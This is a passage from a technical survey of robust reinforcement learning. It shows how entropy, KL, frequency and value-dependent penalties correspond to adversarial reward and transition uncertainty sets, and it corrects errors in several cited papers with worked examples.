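The adversary makes the largest cut it can to every action. The average of those cuts under the policy is the penalty.

With an entropy bonus at temperature 1, the agent plays the two arms with probabilities proportional to $e^{2}$ and $e^{1}$, so it plays the better arm 73 per cent of the time. A KL penalty multiplies those weights by the reference probabilities. With a Tsallis penalty, the agent plays only the better arm at temperature 1 and mixes at 75 to 25 at temperature 2. It mixes only above a threshold, like the agent that faces the Euclidean ball, because both penalties are increasing functions of the norm of $\pi$. An entropy bonus has no such threshold, since it gives every action a positive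 probability at every temperature above zero.

### An adversary that pays for its changes

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka reached a more general duality in 2021, in a paper called *Regularized policies are reward robust*. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, restate it and build on it. Its main tool is the convex conjugate of a penalty, defined as

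$$\Omega^*(\Delta)=\max_{\mu\ge 0}\ \langle\mu,\Delta\rangle-\Omega(\mu),$$

with the penalty written as a function of the occupancy measure $\mu$. A well-behaved convex function is the conjugate of its own conjugate, so $\Omega(\mu)=\max_\Delta\langle\mu,\Delta\rangle-\Omega^*(\Delta)$. Put this into the regularised objective, and the penalty becomes a minimisation over cuts in reward. The objective is concave in $\mu$ and convex in $\Delta$, so one may exchange the order of the agent's maximisation and the adversary's minimisation:

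$$\max_{\mu}\ \langle\mu,r\rangle-\Omega(\mu)\;=\;\min_{\Delta}\Big[\max_{\mu}\,\langle\mu,r-\Delta\rangle+\Omega^*(\Delta)\Big].$$

Here $\mu$ ranges over the occupancy measures that some policy can produce. The right side replaces the penalty on the agent with an adversary, which may choose any reward cuts $\Delta$ but must add $\Omega^*(\Delta)$ to the agent's objective. The result holds for every suitable convex penalty, including penalties on how often the agent visits each state.

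Brekelmans and colleagues turn the payment into a hard limit. For a KL penalty with temperature $\tau$, the payment on each visit to a state is $\tau\big(\sum_a d(a)e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}-1\big)$. The worst cut for a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Delta(a)=\tau\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{d(a)}.$$

At this cut the sum is $\sum_a\pi(a)=1$, so the payment is zero. The adversary therefore loses nothing if it may only use cuts whose payment is zero or less:

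$$\sum_a d(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}\le 1.$$

A KL penalty guarantees that the policy earns at least the value of its regularised objective under any reward function that meets this condition in every state.

With a uniform reference policy and temperature 1, the agent again plays the better of the two arms 73 per cent of the time. The worst-case change lowers the better arm's reward by 0.38 and raises the other's by 0.62, so both arms then give a reward of 1.62.

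The two arms come out equal for a general reason. The best policy under a KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(a)=d(a)\,e^{(Q(a)-V)/\tau},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now, under the nominal reward and with regularised values afterwards, and $V$ is the regularised value of the state. Inserting this into the formula for the worst cut gives $\Delta(a)=Q(a)-V$. This difference is the action's advantage. Once the adversary has subtracted it, every action is worth exactly $V$. Brekelmans and colleagues prove the same for a wider family of divergences that includes the Tsallis case, except that actions the policy never takes may then be worth less than $V$.

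At the optimum, the agent is therefore indifferent between the actions it uses, as players are in the equilibrium of a zero-sum game. It would have no reason to mix them if it knew that the rewards were fixed, but it mixes because any other probabilities would let the adversary do more harm with different rewards.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, start from the entropy bonus itself. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns an adversary that may choose any altered reward $\tilde r$ for which

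$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\ln\sum_a e^{\,r(s_t,a)-\tilde r(s_t,a)}\Big]\le\epsilon,$$

with an integral in place of the inner sum if the actions are continuous. The theorem asserts that for some positive $\epsilon$ the worst-case return equals the entropy-regularised return for every policy that gives all actions a positive probability. They give the worst-case reward as $\tilde r = r-\ln\pi$.

The constant in this statement is not quite right. For a single decision, the worst cut within a limit of $\epsilon$ is $\Delta(a)=\ln\pi(a)+\epsilon$, so the worst-case return is the expected reward plus the entropy *minus* $\epsilon$. The two sides are equal only at $\epsilon=0$. The constant does not change which policy is best, so the two optimisation problems are still linked, but it does determine which reward functions the guarantee covers.

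### Whether the set contains the nominal reward

At $\epsilon=0$, the worst-case reward is 2.31 for each arm, which is more than the better arm's reward in the nominal model. The adversary had to raise both rewards. The same happens in the uncertainty sets of Derman and colleagues. Under an entropy bonus, the most the adversary can cut from the reward for action $a$ is $\ln\pi(a)$. This is negative for any action with a probability below 1, so the adversary must increase that action's reward. If the agent chooses each arm with probability 0.5, the adversary must add at least 0.69 to each reward.

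If an uncertainty set contains the nominal reward, the adversary can leave the reward unchanged, so the penalty, which is the largest expected cut in reward, is at least zero. Negative entropy is below zero for every policy that randomizes over actions, so it cannot be the penalty for any such set.

Adding the constant $\tau\ln|A|$ to the penalty $-\tau H(\pi)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, gives a penalty $\tau(\ln|A|-H(\pi))$ that is never negative. The new penalty equals $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the uniform policy, and its set of possible rewards contains the nominal reward. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that adding the constant reverses two odd conclusions that plots in Eysenbach and Levine's paper suggest: that training with an entropy bonus gives no robustness to the training reward itself, and that a stronger bonus may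 reduce robustness.

Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a version with both the constant and a budget $\epsilon$. For a single state, their condition for policy entropy is

$$\tau\ln\Big(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}\Big)\le\epsilon.$$

With a budget of zero or more, this set contains the nominal reward. The worst-case expected reward is the nominal one minus $\tau(\ln|A|-H(\pi))$ and minus $\epsilon$. Their table of results gives the worst-case reward for policy entropy as $r-\tau\ln\pi-\epsilon$, which lacks a term. To agree with the return in the same row of the table, it must be $r-\tau\ln\pi-\tau\ln|A|-\epsilon$. For the two arms at temperature 1, the different versions give:

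| Version of the entropy set | Contains the nominal reward | Probability of the better arm | Worst-case reward of each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the constant, no budget | no | 0.73 | 2.31 |
| With the constant, no budget | yes | 0.73 | 1.62 |
| With the constant, budget 0.5 | yes | 0.73 | 1.12 |

A larger budget lowers the reward the agent can guarantee, but it does so by the same amount for all policies, so the policy is the same in every row. The policy does depend on the temperature. The left-hand side of the condition lies between the average cut and the largest cut. As the temperature falls towards zero, the left-hand side approaches the largest cut and the set approaches separate equal intervals, against which the agent does not mix actions. As the temperature rises, the left-hand side approaches the average cut. The adversary can then make one action's reward very low if it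 raises another's enough to compensate, and only the uniform policy is safe. Ashlag and colleagues prove these limits for a penalty on state visits and expect similar ones for policy entropy, which the formula for a single state confirms.

### Sets that move with the policy

The robust problem fixes the uncertainty set first and then compares policies by their worst case over it. In the sets of Derman and colleagues, the limit on how far each action's reward can be cut depends on $\pi(a)$, the probability that the policy assigns to that action. Two different policies therefore face different adversaries, and it is unclear why the better score should count as greater robustness. Derman and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and attribute it to the usual regularisers, which apply to the whole action distribution and not to each action. The dependence also explains why an entropy bonus produces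 a stochastic policy even though the limits are separate for each action, since a deterministic policy would suffice against a fixed set of that kind.

The objection can be fully answered for penalties that apply state by state, because the condition $\sum_a d(a)e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}\le1$ depends only on the reference policy and the temperature, not on the policy being evaluated. If every cut obeys $\Delta(a)\le\tau\ln(\pi(a)/d(a))$ for some policy $\pi$, then the sum is at most $\sum_a\pi(a)=1$, so the cuts meet the condition. Conversely, if the cuts meet the condition, some policy $\pi$ has $\pi(a)\ge d(a)e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}$ for every action, and the cuts obey the limits for that policy. The fixed set is thus the union, over all policies, of the sets that Derman and colleagues describe, and it gives every policy the same penalty as before. Within the fixed set, a larger cut to one action's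 reward leaves less room for cuts to the others. The set is therefore s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular, which is consistent with a stochastic policy.

A similar construction works for any continuous convex penalty $\Omega$ on the action probabilities. The uncertainty set contains every reward cut whose expected value is at most $\Omega(\pi)$ under every distribution $\pi$. This set does not depend on the policy, and the largest expected cut under each $\pi$ is $\Omega(\pi)$.

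Eysenbach and Levine's set depends on the policy in another way, because it limits an average over the states that the policy visits. They note that the adversary can look at where the agent goes and concentrate its changes there. It gains nothing by this, because one more unit of $\epsilon$ lowers the expected reward of a visit by exactly one unit in every state. They also describe a smaller set that has an equal limit at each step and does not refer to the policy. This set gives the same worst-case return, although they present it as a weaker adversary.

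The objection about policy-dependent sets therefore fails, but the reason it fails also weakens the claim that regularisation is robustness. If every convex penalty corresponds to a fixed set of reward functions, the existence of such a set is no evidence that a particular penalty protects against anything. The guarantee is useful only if the true reward function is likely to be in the set.

### Whether the adversary resembles a real error

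Eysenbach and Levine tested reward robustness on four simulated control tasks. They trained agents with and without an entropy bonus and scored them on the worst-case reward $r-\ln\pi$. Both kinds of agent collected high nominal reward, but only those trained with the bonus did well on the worst-case reward. The expected value of $r-\ln\pi$ is the expected reward plus the entropy, which is what the agents with the bonus were trained to maximise. The result therefore confirms that the training worked, but it is not evidence of robustness to errors that arise in other ways.

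Because $e^x\ge1+x$, the condition defining the KL set implies that $\sum_a d(a)\Delta(a)\le0$, so the adversary can never lower the expected reward of the reference policy. It also cannot cut the reward of any action by more than $\tau\ln(1/d(a))$. This limit is small for actions the reference policy takes often and large for those it rarely takes. The set could suit a designer who has watched the reference policy for a long time and knows roughly what it earns on average, but is guessing about everything else. Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that such a penalty could represent the uncertainty of agents that learn their rewards from demonstrations or human preferences.

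Even then, the limit $\tau\ln(1/d(a))$ only loosely matches the estimation error. The error in an average over $N$ independent observations is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so an action that the reference policy takes one time in 10,000 should have an error about 70 times that of an action it takes half the time. Its limit is only about 13 times as large. The limit also doesn't tighten as data accumulate, unless the designer lowers the temperature.

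An entropy bonus has a uniform reference policy, so the designer would have to be sure of the average reward over all actions, including those nobody would try. If the designer instead thinks that each reward may be off by up to 0.5, independently of the others, the rewards have separate intervals of equal width, and the designer has no reason to randomise.

This set can differ greatly from the rewards that an ordinary mistake would produce, as one of Eysenbach and Levine's own examples shows. The agent picks a number between −10 and 10 and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance from a target. The adversary moves the target and halves the weight of the penalty. If the target moves from 0 to 1, the quantity that the set limits, $\ln\int e^{r-\tilde r}\,da$, is about 1.9. (Their printed formula adds $\ln 20$, which the integral does not produce.) Leaving the reward unchanged gives $\ln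 20$, about 3, so a limit of 2 would admit the altered reward and exclude the original.

The measure rises to about 20 if the adversary moves the target by 1 and leaves the weight unchanged, which is the mistake a designer might make. Moving the target cuts the reward at the far end of the range by 21, and because of the exponential, that region determines nearly all of the measure, although no sensible policy would go there. Halving the weight keeps the measure low because it raises the reward of distant actions.

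## Reward uncertainty shared across states as a penalty on visits

When each state has its own reward budget, the adversary can use the full budget in every state at once. With 100 states and a Euclidean limit of $\alpha$ in each, it can move the full reward vector by a distance of $10\alpha$, because 100 perpendicular changes of length $\alpha$ combine into a change of length $\sqrt{100}\,\alpha$. Separate budgets suit a designer who thinks every estimate could be at its lowest plausible value at the same time. Independent errors rarely line up this way, because some estimates are too high and others too low. If the states share one budget, the adversary has to choose which states' rewards to change, and the most harmful choice depends on where the agent goes.

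### One budget for all states

Suppose an agent starts at a fork and goes left or right. The choice itself gives no reward. Afterwards the agent stays on its branch forever and receives a reward of 1 per step on the left or 0.9 per step on the right. With $\gamma=0.9$, it makes one visit to the fork and nine discounted visits to its branch, so going left has a return of 9 and going right has a return of 8.1.

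Now let the adversary move the whole list of rewards by a distance of at most $\alpha$, measured in a $p$-norm. The return is $\langle\mu^\pi,r\rangle$, and the occupancy measure does not depend on $r$, so the penalty is the support function of the ball at $\mu^\pi$. This is the main result of Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*:

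$$\min_{\lVert r-r_0\rVert_p\le\alpha}\langle\mu^\pi,r\rangle=\langle\mu^\pi,r_0\rangle-\alpha\lVert\mu^\pi\rVert_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

The worst reward function is

$$r(s,a)=r_0(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)}{\lVert\mu^\pi\rVert_q}\right)^{q-1}.$$

For the Euclidean ball, $p=q=2$, the adversary cuts each reward in proportion to how often the agent collects it. For $p=1$, the sum of the absolute changes is limited, and the adversary applies the whole change to the most visited pair, as in the machine example. For $p=\infty$, each reward can change by up to $\alpha$ independently of the others, so the penalty is $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy.

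If the agent goes left at the fork with probability $x$, the penalty under the shared Euclidean budget is $\alpha\sqrt{82}\sqrt{x^2+(1-x)^2}$. With a separate budget in each state, the penalty is $\alpha\big(9+\sqrt{x^2+(1-x)^2}\big)$, so randomizing between left and right reduces only the fork's contribution.

| Radius $\alpha$ | Best probability of left, separate budgets | Worst case | Best probability of left, shared budget | Worst case |
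|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 8.50 | 1 | 8.55 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 7.00 | 0.69 | 7.35 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.57 | 5.38 |

With separate budgets the agent always goes left until $\alpha$ reaches 0.9, but with a shared budget it starts to choose randomly between the branches when $\alpha$ is about 0.1, the difference between their rewards. The guarantee holds on average over the agent's random choice. In a single run the agent takes one branch, where the adversary may reduce its reward by more than the average.

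Whether a shared budget is less pessimistic than separate intervals depends partly on the radius the designer chooses. Suppose each of 100 rewards has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The return of a given policy then has standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\mu^\pi\rVert_2$. With $\alpha=1.65\sigma$, the true return exceeds the penalised return with probability 95 per cent, but a ball of that radius almost never contains the true reward function. To contain it with probability 95 per cent, the ball needs a radius of about $11\sigma$, which would let the adversary lower a single reward by the full $11\sigma$. Separate intervals with the same coverage need a half-width of about $3.5\sigma$. Separate intervals therefore give a better guarantee for a policy that spends nearly all its time on one state-action pair, while the ball gives a better one for a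 policy that visits many pairs.

### Choosing visits instead of actions

The penalised return is not concave in the action probabilities, but it is concave in the occupancy measure. A list of nonnegative numbers $\mu(s,a)$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when the visits balance in every state $s'$:

$$\sum_a\mu(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a),$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of the starting state. These equations are linear. The objective is a linear function minus a norm, and norms are convex, so every local maximum is a global one. The solution gives a policy directly, since $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the share of the visits to $s$ on which the agent takes $a$.

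The norm ball is one case of a more general result. Grand-Clément shows that reward uncertainty remains tractable without any rectangularity for several kinds of set:

- A finite list of possible reward functions gives a linear program, with one constraint for each function.
- A polytope also gives a linear program, after one replaces the adversary's minimisation by its dual.
- A set with finitely many convex constraints gives a convex program, provided that the same duality holds.
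- For other convex, closed and bounded sets, iterative methods work as long as one can optimise a linear function over the set.

For convex, closed and bounded sets, he also proves that the agent's maximisation and the adversary's minimisation give the same value in either order. The robust policy is then optimal for a reward function in the set. At the fork with a shared radius of 0.5, that reward function makes both branches worth 5.38. Solving the ordinary problem with it would not identify the 57 to 43 mixture, because every mixture of the two branches is optimal for that reward function.

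Grand-Clément proves no hardness result for uncertain rewards alone, since his proof that evaluating a fixed policy can be intractable also needs uncertain transition probabilities. When the transition probabilities are fixed, any difficulty must come from the set of possible rewards. For example, if the adversary can remove the reward from any group of states in which no two are neighbours, finding the worst group is the maximum-weight independent set problem, which is NP-hard in general.

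A finite list of several reward functions is not convex, so an agent that sees its rewards may be able to guarantee more than the linear program's answer. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a single state has two actions. One gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the agent isn't told which. Choosing by coin toss at every step guarantees an expected return of 5 for $\gamma=0.9$, the most that an agent can secure without seeing its rewards. An agent that sees its first reward learns which action is better and can guarantee 9.5.

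### Training with a frequency penalty

Listing every state-action pair is impractical in large problems, so Gadot and colleagues also give a learning algorithm. Evaluating a fixed policy takes about as much computation as in an ordinary MDP. One computes the policy's occupancy measure, uses it in the formula for the worst reward function, and evaluates the policy under that reward. Improving the policy state by state does not work, because a new action in one state changes how often other states are visited, which changes the worst reward function. The robust Bellman equation does not help either, because it solves the problem for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the ball.

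Gadot and colleagues use gradient ascent instead. The gradient of the worst-case return is the ordinary policy gradient under the reward function that is worst for the current policy, so the agent alternates between finding that function and taking a small gradient step under it. They prove that the gap to the best worst-case return shrinks like $1/k$ after $k$ steps, so reaching an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ steps, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$ in the result they cite for uncertain transition kernels.

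They state this rate for every $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, but their argument works only up to $p=2$, which includes the Euclidean ball. The argument needs the gradient of the penalty to change at a bounded rate. For $p>2$, the gradient contains $\mu(s,a)^{q-1}$ with an exponent below 1, and the rate of change of this term grows without bound as an action's probability approaches zero.

For continuous problems, they train a neural network to estimate the visit frequencies. The update they print moves the estimate for a state towards its starting probability plus $\gamma$ times the estimate for the *next* state. This is the wrong direction, because visits to a state depend on the states that lead to it. In the machine example, with a running start and the policy "run fast, repair when broken", the printed rule converges to 5/6 for the broken state, whose true occupancy is 1/3. If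 their code follows this rule, their large experiments do not test the penalty in the theorem.

Gadot and colleagues compared a shared budget with a rectangular baseline on small random problems with 5, 10 or 15 states, five actions and $\gamma=0.99$. They trained one policy with a Euclidean radius of $\alpha$ for the whole reward function and another, the baseline, with a radius of $\alpha$ in every state. They then drew 1,000 reward functions from a normal distribution around the nominal one, with correlated errors, and scored each policy by the average of its worst 5 per cent of returns. They report the scores only in a plot. The policy with the shared budget scored higher, and its score depended less on the choice of $\alpha$.

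The test favours the shared budget in two ways. At equal $\alpha$, the rectangular set extends up to $\sqrt{15}$ (about 3.9) times as far as the shared-budget set, so it becomes too large at a smaller $\alpha$. The test also scores both policies on a measure close to the shared-budget policy's own training objective. For normally distributed errors, the average of the worst 5 per cent of returns is the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations. If the errors were also independent with equal standard deviation $\sigma$, this score would be exactly the frequency-regularised objective with $\alpha=2.06\sigma$, but they are correlated, so the match is only approximate.

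The larger tests used two simulated control tasks, a car that must climb out of a valley and a four-legged robot called Ant. The baselines were PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and domain randomisation, which varies the reward during training. Neither is a rectangular method. The reward included a penalty for small accelerations (the car) or for staying near the centre line (Ant), and the range of the penalty changed at test time. For Ant, the range was 1 in training and between 0 and 4 in testing. Across ten random seeds, the frequency-regularised agents did better than both baselines when the range was far from its training value. They also beat PPO under the unchanged reward, which Gadot and colleagues attribute to a general benefit of regularisation. That benefit may also explain part of their advantage under changed rewards.

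### The entropy of the visited states

A norm is one way to penalise concentrated visits, and entropy is another. Let $d(s)$ be the share of its discounted time that the agent spends in state $s$, let $H(d)$ be the entropy of these shares, and let $S$ be the number of states. Let $\Delta(s)$ be the cut in the policy's expected reward in state $s$. The adversary may choose any cuts with

$$\tau\ln\Big(\frac1S\sum_s e^{\Delta(s)/\tau}\Big)\le\epsilon.$$

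Ashlag and colleagues prove that, for every policy, the worst-case reward per step is then exactly $\tau(\ln S-H(d))+\epsilon$ below the nominal one. Training with a state-entropy bonus therefore solves a reward-robust problem. The worst-case cut to the reward in state $s$ is $\Delta(s)=\tau\ln(S\,d(s))+\epsilon$. (As with policy entropy, their printed formula omits the term with $\ln S$, the logarithm of the number of states.) With no budget ($\epsilon=0$), the adversary lowers the reward in states where the agent spends more than $1/S$ of its time and raises it in the others.

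As written, the set depends on the policy, because $\Delta(s)$ is an average over the policy's actions. If the adversary must change the rewards of all actions in a state by the same amount, $\Delta(s)$ no longer depends on the policy, so neither does the set, and the worst case stays the same. State entropy therefore protects against reward errors that depend on the state but not on the action.

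As the temperature rises, the set grows between the same two extremes as for policy entropy, from a limit of $\epsilon$ on the largest cut to a limit of $\epsilon$ on the average cut. For two states and $\epsilon=0.5$, the most the adversary can take from one state is:

| Temperature | If the other state's reward stays the same | If the adversary may raise the other state's reward |
|---|---|---|
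| Near 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 7.43 |
| Towards infinity | 1 | no limit |

The upper limit is much weaker than a bound on the sum of absolute changes, as the last column shows, although Ashlag and colleagues describe the two as similar. In the limit, only a policy that spends equal time in every state has a finite worst case, and in many MDPs no such policy exists.

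They also contrast the information the two adversaries need. The worst reward for policy entropy depends only on the action probabilities in the current state, so they call that adversary locally informed. The worst reward for state entropy depends on where the agent spends its time, so that adversary needs global knowledge of the agent's behaviour.

At the fork, with a temperature of 0.1, an agent with a policy-entropy bonus goes left with probability 0.9999, because choosing randomly there earns the bonus on only one visit. An agent with a state-entropy bonus goes left with probability 0.73, because choosing randomly spreads nine discounted visits across the two branches. Each branch offers only one action, so an adversary that has no budget and knows only the action probabilities cannot lower the reward there. An adversary that knows where the agent goes lowers the reward on the left branch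 and raises it on the right until both are 0.93.

If the left branch gave no reward, the first agent would collect about 0.001 and the second 2.18. The second agent does better in this case because it sometimes goes right. When the nominal rewards are correct, it collects 0.24 less than the possible 9. The theorem does not guarantee the second agent's advantage, because a reward cut of 1 is far larger than the set allows at this temperature.

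### Reward functions that differ without changing the ranking

These sets all measure how much the rewards change, but some changes, such as potential-based shaping, do not affect which policy is better. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, propose grouping reward functions that differ only by shaping and keeping one from each group. An adversary that searches with noisy gradient estimates then no longer wastes steps moving between equivalent rewards.

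Liu and colleagues prove that each policy has the same worst-case return over the smaller set as over the original one. The proof requires shaping to leave returns unchanged, so they set the potential of the start state to zero. The result fails without that convention. For example, if the rewards of two actions can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, every policy has a worst-case return of 0. Liu and colleagues illustrate their method on such a problem by replacing each pair $(r_1,r_2)$ with $(r_1-r_2,\,0)$. If nothing else changes, an agent that takes the first action with probability $x$ now has a worst-case return of $-x$ and should always take the second. The replacement preserves worst-case returns only if later rewards make up for the shift.

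When the convention holds, the theorem also implies that the method cannot make the ideal solution more robust, so any gain must come from easier optimisation. Liu and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with an explicit adversary and a Euclidean reward set. In the ordinary version, a substantial fraction of each adversary update lay along shaping directions. Removing those directions raised the worst-case return.

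Their method for larger tasks has no explicit adversary, because projecting every reward function an adversary tries would be too slow. Instead, they project only the nominal reward and train with an entropy or KL penalty. To project it, they train a neural network to learn the potential that gives the smallest equivalent reward under the measure that defines the uncertainty set. For entropy and KL sets, they prove that the penalised objective equals the worst case up to a constant. But the projected reward gives every policy the same return as the original, so this objective has the same optimum as ordinary entropy- or KL-regularised training. Neither method updates an adversary, so any gain over ordinary training most plausibly comes from the shaped reward being easier to learn from.

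The measured gains are still considerable. Liu and colleagues compared PPO with and without the projection on eight tasks, with five random seeds each:

| | Entropy penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gain | 9.2% (Humanoid) | 12.1% (Reacher) |
| Largest gain | 37.7% (Seaquest) | 107.7% (HalfCheetah) |
| Gain in the average raw score | 17.6% | 39.0% |
| Average of the eight percentage gains | 18.0% | 33.7% |

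The third row, the average that Liu and colleagues report, combines scores on very different scales, so tasks with scores in the thousands dominate it. All these scores use the original reward, so they show better learning on the nominal task rather than robustness.

To test robustness on walking and running robots, Liu and colleagues added random shifts to the training reward that could reward moving backwards, and then scored the agents on the original reward. On the two-legged Walker2d with the largest shift, the projected agent scored −188 and the baseline −260. The score fell steadily from −188 to −260 as they gradually added the removed shaping term back, which links the gain to removing that term. But both agents failed at the task, since the same methods scored about 3,400 and 2,900 when trained on the unshifted reward.

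Using a representative seems to matter more than which one is used. A projection that ignored the shape of the uncertainty set scored −199, and its confidence interval overlaps that of the full method. The algorithm's convergence guarantee assumes that the loss for learning the potential is strongly convex, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not directly apply to neural networks.

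## Transition uncertainty as a penalty that depends on the value function

The penalties for reward uncertainty depend only on action probabilities or visit frequencies. A transition adversary harms the agent by sending it to worse states, so the penalty for transition uncertainty also depends on the value function that the agent is trying to compute.

### Adding the kernel to the theorem

Derman and colleagues extended their result on reward uncertainty to an adversary that may alter both parts of the model. In state $s$, let it add $z(a)$ to the reward for action $a$, and $p(s',a)$ to the probability of moving to $s'$ after that action. It chooses $z$ from a set $\mathcal{R}_s$ and $p$ from a set $\mathcal{P}_s$, separately in every state, and neither choice restricts the other. The robust value function of a policy is the largest $v$ that satisfies the following for every permitted $z$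 and $p$:

$$v(s)\le T_0v(s)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,z(a)+\gamma\sum_{a,s'}p(s',a)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,v(s').$$

The first sum is the inner product of $z$ with the action probabilities, as in the reward-robust case. The second is the inner product of the table $p$ with another table, written $v\pi_s$, whose entry for next state $s'$ and action $a$ is $v(s')\,\pi(a\mid s)$. Minimising the two sums separately gives one inequality per state:

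$$v(s)\le T_0v(s)-\sigma_{\mathcal{R}_s}(-\pi_s)-\sigma_{\mathcal{P}_s}(-\gamma\, v\pi_s).$$

The two penalties add up because the adversary chooses the rewards and the transitions independently. It would do less harm if it had to divide one budget between them.

Now let $\mathcal{P}_s$ be a Euclidean ball of radius $\beta$. Its support function is $\beta$ times the length of the table $\gamma v\pi_s$. The squared entries of $v\pi_s$ sum to $\lVert v\rVert_2^2\,\lVert\pi_s\rVert_2^2$, so the penalty is

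$$\gamma\,\beta\,\lVert v\rVert_2\,\lVert\pi_s\rVert_2 .$$

If changes to the rewards are also limited to a Euclidean norm of $\alpha$, the total penalty is $(\alpha+\gamma\beta\lVert v\rVert_2)\lVert\pi_s\rVert_2$. For any given $v$, a transition limit of $\beta$ has the same effect as a reward limit of $\gamma\beta\lVert v\rVert_2$. The designer sets $\alpha$ in advance, but $\gamma\beta\lVert v\rVert_2$ changes with $v$.

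### The twice-regularised operator

Derman and colleagues turn the right-hand side into a Bellman operator:

$$[T^{\pi}_{R^2}v](s)=T_0v(s)-\lVert\pi_s\rVert_2\,(\alpha_s+\gamma\beta_s\lVert v\rVert_2).$$

They call it twice regularised because it penalises both the policy and the value function. The ordinary theory of regularised MDPs does not cover it, since the penalties there depend on the policy alone. To prove that the operator preserves order and is a contraction, they assume that for some $\epsilon_s>0$ the radius in each state satisfies

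$$\beta_s\le\min\left(\frac{1-\gamma-\epsilon_s}{\gamma\sqrt{S}},\ \ \min_{u,w}\,u^{\top}P_0(\cdot\mid s,\cdot)\,w\right),$$

where $S$ is the number of states, and $u$ and $w$ range over all vectors of length 1 with no negative entries.

The second bound is the smallest nominal probability of any transition from $s$, although they describe its interpretation as unclear. It prevents the adversary from making a probability negative. The vectors $u$ and $w$ are nonnegative and have length 1, so the entries of each sum to at least 1, and $u^\top P_0 w$ is at least the smallest entry of the table $P_0(\cdot\mid s,\cdot)$. Putting all the weight of $u$ and $w$ on that entry attains this minimum.

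The first bound is needed because the ball contains tables whose rows do not sum to 1. A change of length $\beta$ can raise the total probability of the next states from 1 to as much as $1 + \beta\sqrt S$. The bound keeps $\gamma$ times this total below 1.

Suppose there are two states and one action, every reward is 1, and the process moves to either state with probability one half. With $\gamma=0.9$ the value function is $v=(10,10)$. No valid kernel can change the return, because both states are worth 10. But the Euclidean norm of $(10,10)$ is 14.1, so a radius of 0.05, which meets both bounds, gives a penalty of $0.9\times0.05\times14.1=0.64$ per step. The worst table in the ball lowers each of the two probabilities by 0.035, so they sum to 0.93. The missing 0.07 acts like a probability that the process ends with no further reward. Solving the penalised equation gives each state a value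 of 6.1 instead of 10.

If every reward is −1 instead, the values are −10 and the adversary adds probability, so the next-state probabilities sum to 1.07. This raises the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.964 and lowers the values to −27.5. If every reward is 0, the penalty is also 0. Under valid kernels, adding a constant to all rewards would not change the harm, but with these invalid kernels the harm is 3.9, 17.5 or 0, depending on where the designer happened to put the zero of the reward scale.

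The case with negative rewards also shows why the condition tightens as $\gamma$ approaches 1. As the radius rises towards 0.079, the first bound for two states, the effective discount factor approaches 1 and the values fall without limit. With $\gamma=0.99$, an excess of about 1 per cent is enough to bring that factor to 1, so the bound drops to 0.007 for two states and 0.001 for a hundred. The restriction comes from the invalid tables in the ball, because the robust Bellman operator for a set of valid kernels is a contraction with factor $\gamma$ at any radius. Derman and colleagues instead attribute the tightening to a longer horizon and greater randomness. If the change is measured by the sum of its absolute entries, the first bound becomes $(1-\gamma-\epsilon_s)/\gamma$, which doesn't depend on the number of states.

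The second bound is harder to meet because it forces the radius to zero in any state from which even one transition is impossible under the nominal kernel. One of their experiments uses a radius of 0.01 on a ten-by-ten grid, where a single step reaches only neighbouring cells, so the second bound fails in every state. The first bound holds only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.91. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and their algorithm did converge in this experiment, although their theorem does not guarantee it.

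On a smaller maze, evaluating a policy with the penalty gave the same values as evaluating it with a numerical solver as the adversary. This confirms the algebra and suggests that the solver searched the same ball, including transition tables whose rows are not probability distributions, since an adversary restricted to valid distributions would have lowered the values less.

### Value spread

Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, call this set unrealistic and add the missing requirement, that the changes to each action's transition probabilities must sum to zero. For any number $\omega$, such a change $c$ satisfies $\langle c,v\rangle=\langle c,v-\omega\mathbf{1}\rangle$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. If $c$ has $p$-norm at most $\beta$, the inner product is at least $-\beta\lVert v-\omega\mathbf{1}\rVert_q$,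 with $1/p+1/q=1$. This holds for every $\omega$, so the best bound uses the $\omega$ that makes the norm smallest:

$$\min_{\lVert c\rVert_p\le\beta,\ \sum c=0}\langle c,v\rangle=-\beta\,\kappa_q(v),\qquad \kappa_q(v)=\min_{\omega}\lVert v-\omega\mathbf{1}\rVert_q .$$

Kumar and colleagues prove that some change attains the bound. In the Euclidean case the best $\omega$ is the average value, and the worst change points in the direction opposite to $v-\omega\mathbf{1}$. The quantity $\kappa_q(v)$ is the value spread, the distance of the values from a common level. It has a closed form for three common limits:

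| Limit on the changes | Value spread | Spread of (10,10) | Spread of (10,0) | Norm of (10,10) | Norm of (10,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
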